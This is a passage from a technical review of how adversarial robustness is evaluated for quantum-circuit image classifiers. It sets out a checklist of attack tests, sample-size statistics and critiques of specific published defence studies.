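A secret encoding does not protect against an attacker who edits the image before the sender encodes it, because the decoder reverses the encoding for an altered image just as it does for a clean one. Most attacks on classical data alter the input before encoding.

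Gong and colleagues' simulations, with four to fourteen qubits, confirm that the gradients shrink, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds. A convincing test would report accuracy against three attackers: one who doesn't know the encoder, one who can query a fixed encoder, and one who knows it.

Another proposed defence hides the data in a secret error-correcting code. If the code uses five physical qubits for each logical qubit, an attack on a fraction τ of the physical qubits affects at most a fraction 200τ² of the logical qubits, with 90% probability. This bound guarantees an improvement only if τ is below 0.5%. In a system with fewer than 200 physical qubits, altering even one qubit exceeds that limit, so the bound guarantees no improvement.

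### The checks

1. Attack the finished model with PGD, using more steps than in training and several random starts. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. This catches a circuit that has learned to resist only the training attack. If a single FGSM step does more damage than PGD, the longer attack has got stuck.
2. Run an attack that needs no gradients, such as a random search, a boundary search or a genetic algorithm. Add transfer attacks from a separately trained circuit. If any of these beats white-box PGD, the gradients are probably masked.
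3. Design an attack for the particular defence. This catches defences that merely disrupt standard attacks.
4. Increase the perturbation until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace one digit with another, so a curve that levels off above zero points to a failing attack or to labels randomised by shot noise.
5. Report clean accuracy beside adversarial accuracy, both as shares of all test inputs. This catches a classifier that seems stable because it is guessing.
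6. Train a classical model of similar size on the same inputs, at the same resolution and to similar clean accuracy. Apply the same defence and attacks to it. This catches gains that come from small models or blurred images and have nothing to do with quantum mechanics.
7. Use enough test inputs, and repeat the training from different starting angles. This catches differences due to chance.

The third check, which takes the most work, is to design an attack for the specific defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports such attacks on thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and code for possible weaknesses, wrote a loss that gradient descent could follow, ran the attack, and revised the loss based on the results. For a distilled circuit this means attacking the readouts, and for a smoothed one it means averaging over the noise. For a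 circuit defended by hardware noise, the attacker can compute the adversarial examples on a noise-free copy.

Passing every check does not prove robustness. Several of the checks come from a list of warning signs by Athalye and colleagues. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that these signs miss some cases of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the items on its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A checklist can also be filled in as a formality. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers that checklist item by item, but counts Carlini and Wagner's standard attack as adaptive, alongside an attack built for its own model.

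### How many test images are enough

Suppose a defended circuit labels 80 of 100 attacked images correctly. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

With p̂ = 0.8, n = 100 images and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is (0.819 ± 0.081)/1.038, or 71% to 87%. With 1,000 images, it narrows to 77% to 82%.

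If the defended circuit classifies 80% of 100 images correctly and the undefended circuit classifies 70% of a different 100, the gain is 10 ± 12 percentage points, so the defence may have made no difference. Testing both circuits on the same images is more informative. If the defence corrects 14 errors and introduces four, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The ±12-point interval covers only the choice of images. Retraining the same circuit may change the result by more than that, and only repeated training can show by how much.

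### How encoding, depth and noise change the result

Nowmi and colleagues tested undefended nine-qubit circuits with a classical output layer on the ten MNIST digits and 23 families of Android malware. They compressed each input to nine numbers for angle encoding and 512 for amplitude encoding, and compared the circuits with a classical network. The table gives accuracies on the digits.

| Model | Clean | Clean, with 1% gate noise | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 |
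|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle encoding, 2 layers | 66.0% | 59.2% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Angle encoding, 50 layers | 76.9% | 9.9% | 25.4% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Amplitude encoding, 2 layers | 50.7% | 9.9% | 13.9% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 92.6% | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classical network | 96.6% | – | 94.1% | 31.6% | 9.0% |

A one-step attack is not enough to test robustness. In the last row, at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the classical network kept 31.6% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, but only 9.0% under PGD, which takes multiple steps.

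Nowmi and colleagues conclude that shallow angle-encoded circuits are the more robust quantum design and that amplitude-encoded ones collapse, but the attacks on the two designs differed in size. A change of 0.01 to each of nine numbers has a total length of 0.03, while the same change to each of 512 numbers has a length of 0.23. If the attack acted on amplitudes already scaled to length 1, a limit of 0.1 per number would allow a change more than twice as long as the data vector, and an accuracy of zero would be weak evidence about the encoding.

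The halving of accuracy with angle encoding also needs explaining. If a two-layer circuit loads nine values twice as standard rotation angles, shifting each value by 0.01 moves the final state by a trace distance of at most 18 × 0.005 = 0.09. There are several possible explanations for such a large drop in accuracy, and each would imply something different about the circuit. The margins may have been very thin, the inputs may have been rescaled, or the attack may have changed the pixels before compression.

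Depth affected the two encodings differently. On the malware data, under PGD with a limit of 0.01, the angle-encoded circuit's accuracy fell from 19.4% at two layers to 4.2% at fifty, while the amplitude-encoded circuit's rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. This fits the slope bound, since extra layers can magnify a change to the data if each layer loads the data again, but not if the circuit loads it only once.

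With gate noise, classifiers using amplitude encoding did no better than guessing, even with only two layers. Preparing 512 amplitudes takes on the order of 500 two-qubit gates, and if each has a 1% chance of error, fewer than one run in a hundred would be free of errors. Nowmi and colleagues did not run FGSM or PGD with noise because their software could not compute gradients for noisy circuits. They could still have taken the adversarial examples generated on the noise-free circuits and tested them on the noisy ones.

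#### When a ratio hides the accuracy

One study measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, a ratio that can make a useless classifier look robust. In one test, the attack flipped half of the training labels. With gate noise, the ten-layer angle-encoded circuit scored 3.33 on the malware data, because its accuracy rose from 4.9% without the attack to about 16% with it. The noisy amplitude-encoded circuits scored close to 1 on the digits because they performed at about chance level both with and without the attack.

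An error in the clean accuracy also distorts the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. One table lists the ten-layer angle-encoded circuit's accuracy on clean digits as 83.6%, but the attack tables list it as 71.7%. The circuit's ratio after label flipping is 0.79, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for shallower circuits, which looks like an effect of depth. If the researchers divided by 83.6%, dividing by 71.7% instead raises the ratio to 0.92 and removes most of that effect.

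With flipped labels and no gate noise, the fifty-layer amplitude-encoded circuit kept about 90% accuracy on the digits, while the classical network fell to about 49%. But a model with few parameters has less capacity to memorise wrong labels, so a classical network matched to the circuit in size and clean accuracy might do equally well.

Nowmi and colleagues also tested poisoning with QUID, an attack that chooses wrong training labels by comparing encoded states. When the attacker poisoned 70% of the digit labels, noise lowered the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 60.4%, and they suggest that noise can act as a natural defence. But with only 10% poisoned, noise raised the rate from 7.1% to 57.1%. The success rate includes the many mistakes that the noisy circuit makes whatever the attacker does.

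### How small the tested systems are

The 2026 survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues tabulates 21 prominent studies of defences, 13 of which concern changes to inputs at test time. Nine of those 13 give a number of qubits, which ranges from 3 to 20 and exceeds 12 in only two studies. Eight of the 13 use MNIST digits. Only one of the 21, the experiment by Ren and colleagues, is listed as using real hardware. The studies of attacks on test-time inputs used between 2 and 12 qubits.

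An ordinary computer can simulate every circuit of this size exactly, so researchers have little reason to leave out a white-box attack with exact gradients, even when the defended classifier runs on a noisy chip. Because the circuits are small, these studies also provide little evidence about barren plateaus in circuits too large to simulate exactly.

### The main studies against the checks

The next table applies the attack checks to the main experiments. "None known" means that no such test of the defended model is known.

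| Study and defence | Gradient attack on the defended model | Attack without gradients | Attacked test inputs | Most useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, adversarial training | Apparently, with the training attack | None known | 2,000 | PGD with more steps and a fixed limit |
| Ren and colleagues, adversarial training | No, stored examples | None known | At most 100 | New attack on the retrained circuit |
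| Montalbano and Banchi, adversarial training | No, stored examples | None known | 9 | Same attack on both models, more images |
| West and colleagues, adversarial training | No, examples from other circuits | None known | 250 | PGD on the retrained circuit |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training | Unclear | None known | Unclear | New attack with newly selected pixels |
| Jin and colleagues, new classifier | No | Yes, but perhaps not on the new classifier | About 100 | PGD on a simulated copy |
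| Du and colleagues, circuit noise | Yes, with 300 shots per probability | None known | Fewer than 100 | Same attack with exact probabilities |
| Winderl and colleagues, circuit noise | Yes, mostly one step | None known | 200 for photographs | PGD on exact readouts |
| Saxena and colleagues, smoothing | Yes, PGD | None known | 1,000 | Classical model behind the same linear layer |
| Gong and colleagues, random encoding | No attack | No attack | None | Attack by someone who knows the encoder |

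The attack checks matter less for Saxena and colleagues' result than for the others, because a valid certificate covers every attack within its radius. The checks on clean accuracy, classical baselines and sample size still apply.

The gap matters most for the studies that used stored adversarial examples. The most similar classical method in Athalye and colleagues' comparison is cascade adversarial training, which attacks one network, stores the resulting examples and trains a second network on them together with fresh one-step attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR photographs was 15% under a strong attack with a perturbation limit of 0.015. Madry and colleagues' method, which computes new multi-step attacks throughout training, had 47% accuracy at about twice that limit. The networks also differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a circuit retrained on stored examples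 to withstand a new attack.

Fair classical baselines are also scarce. West and colleagues compared their circuits with far larger networks, and Zhang and colleagues gave their network coarser images than the circuit received. West and colleagues' argument from meaningful-looking perturbations also warrants caution, because an earlier defence, ME-Net, had interpretable gradients but only very moderate robustness, according to the 2024 retest.
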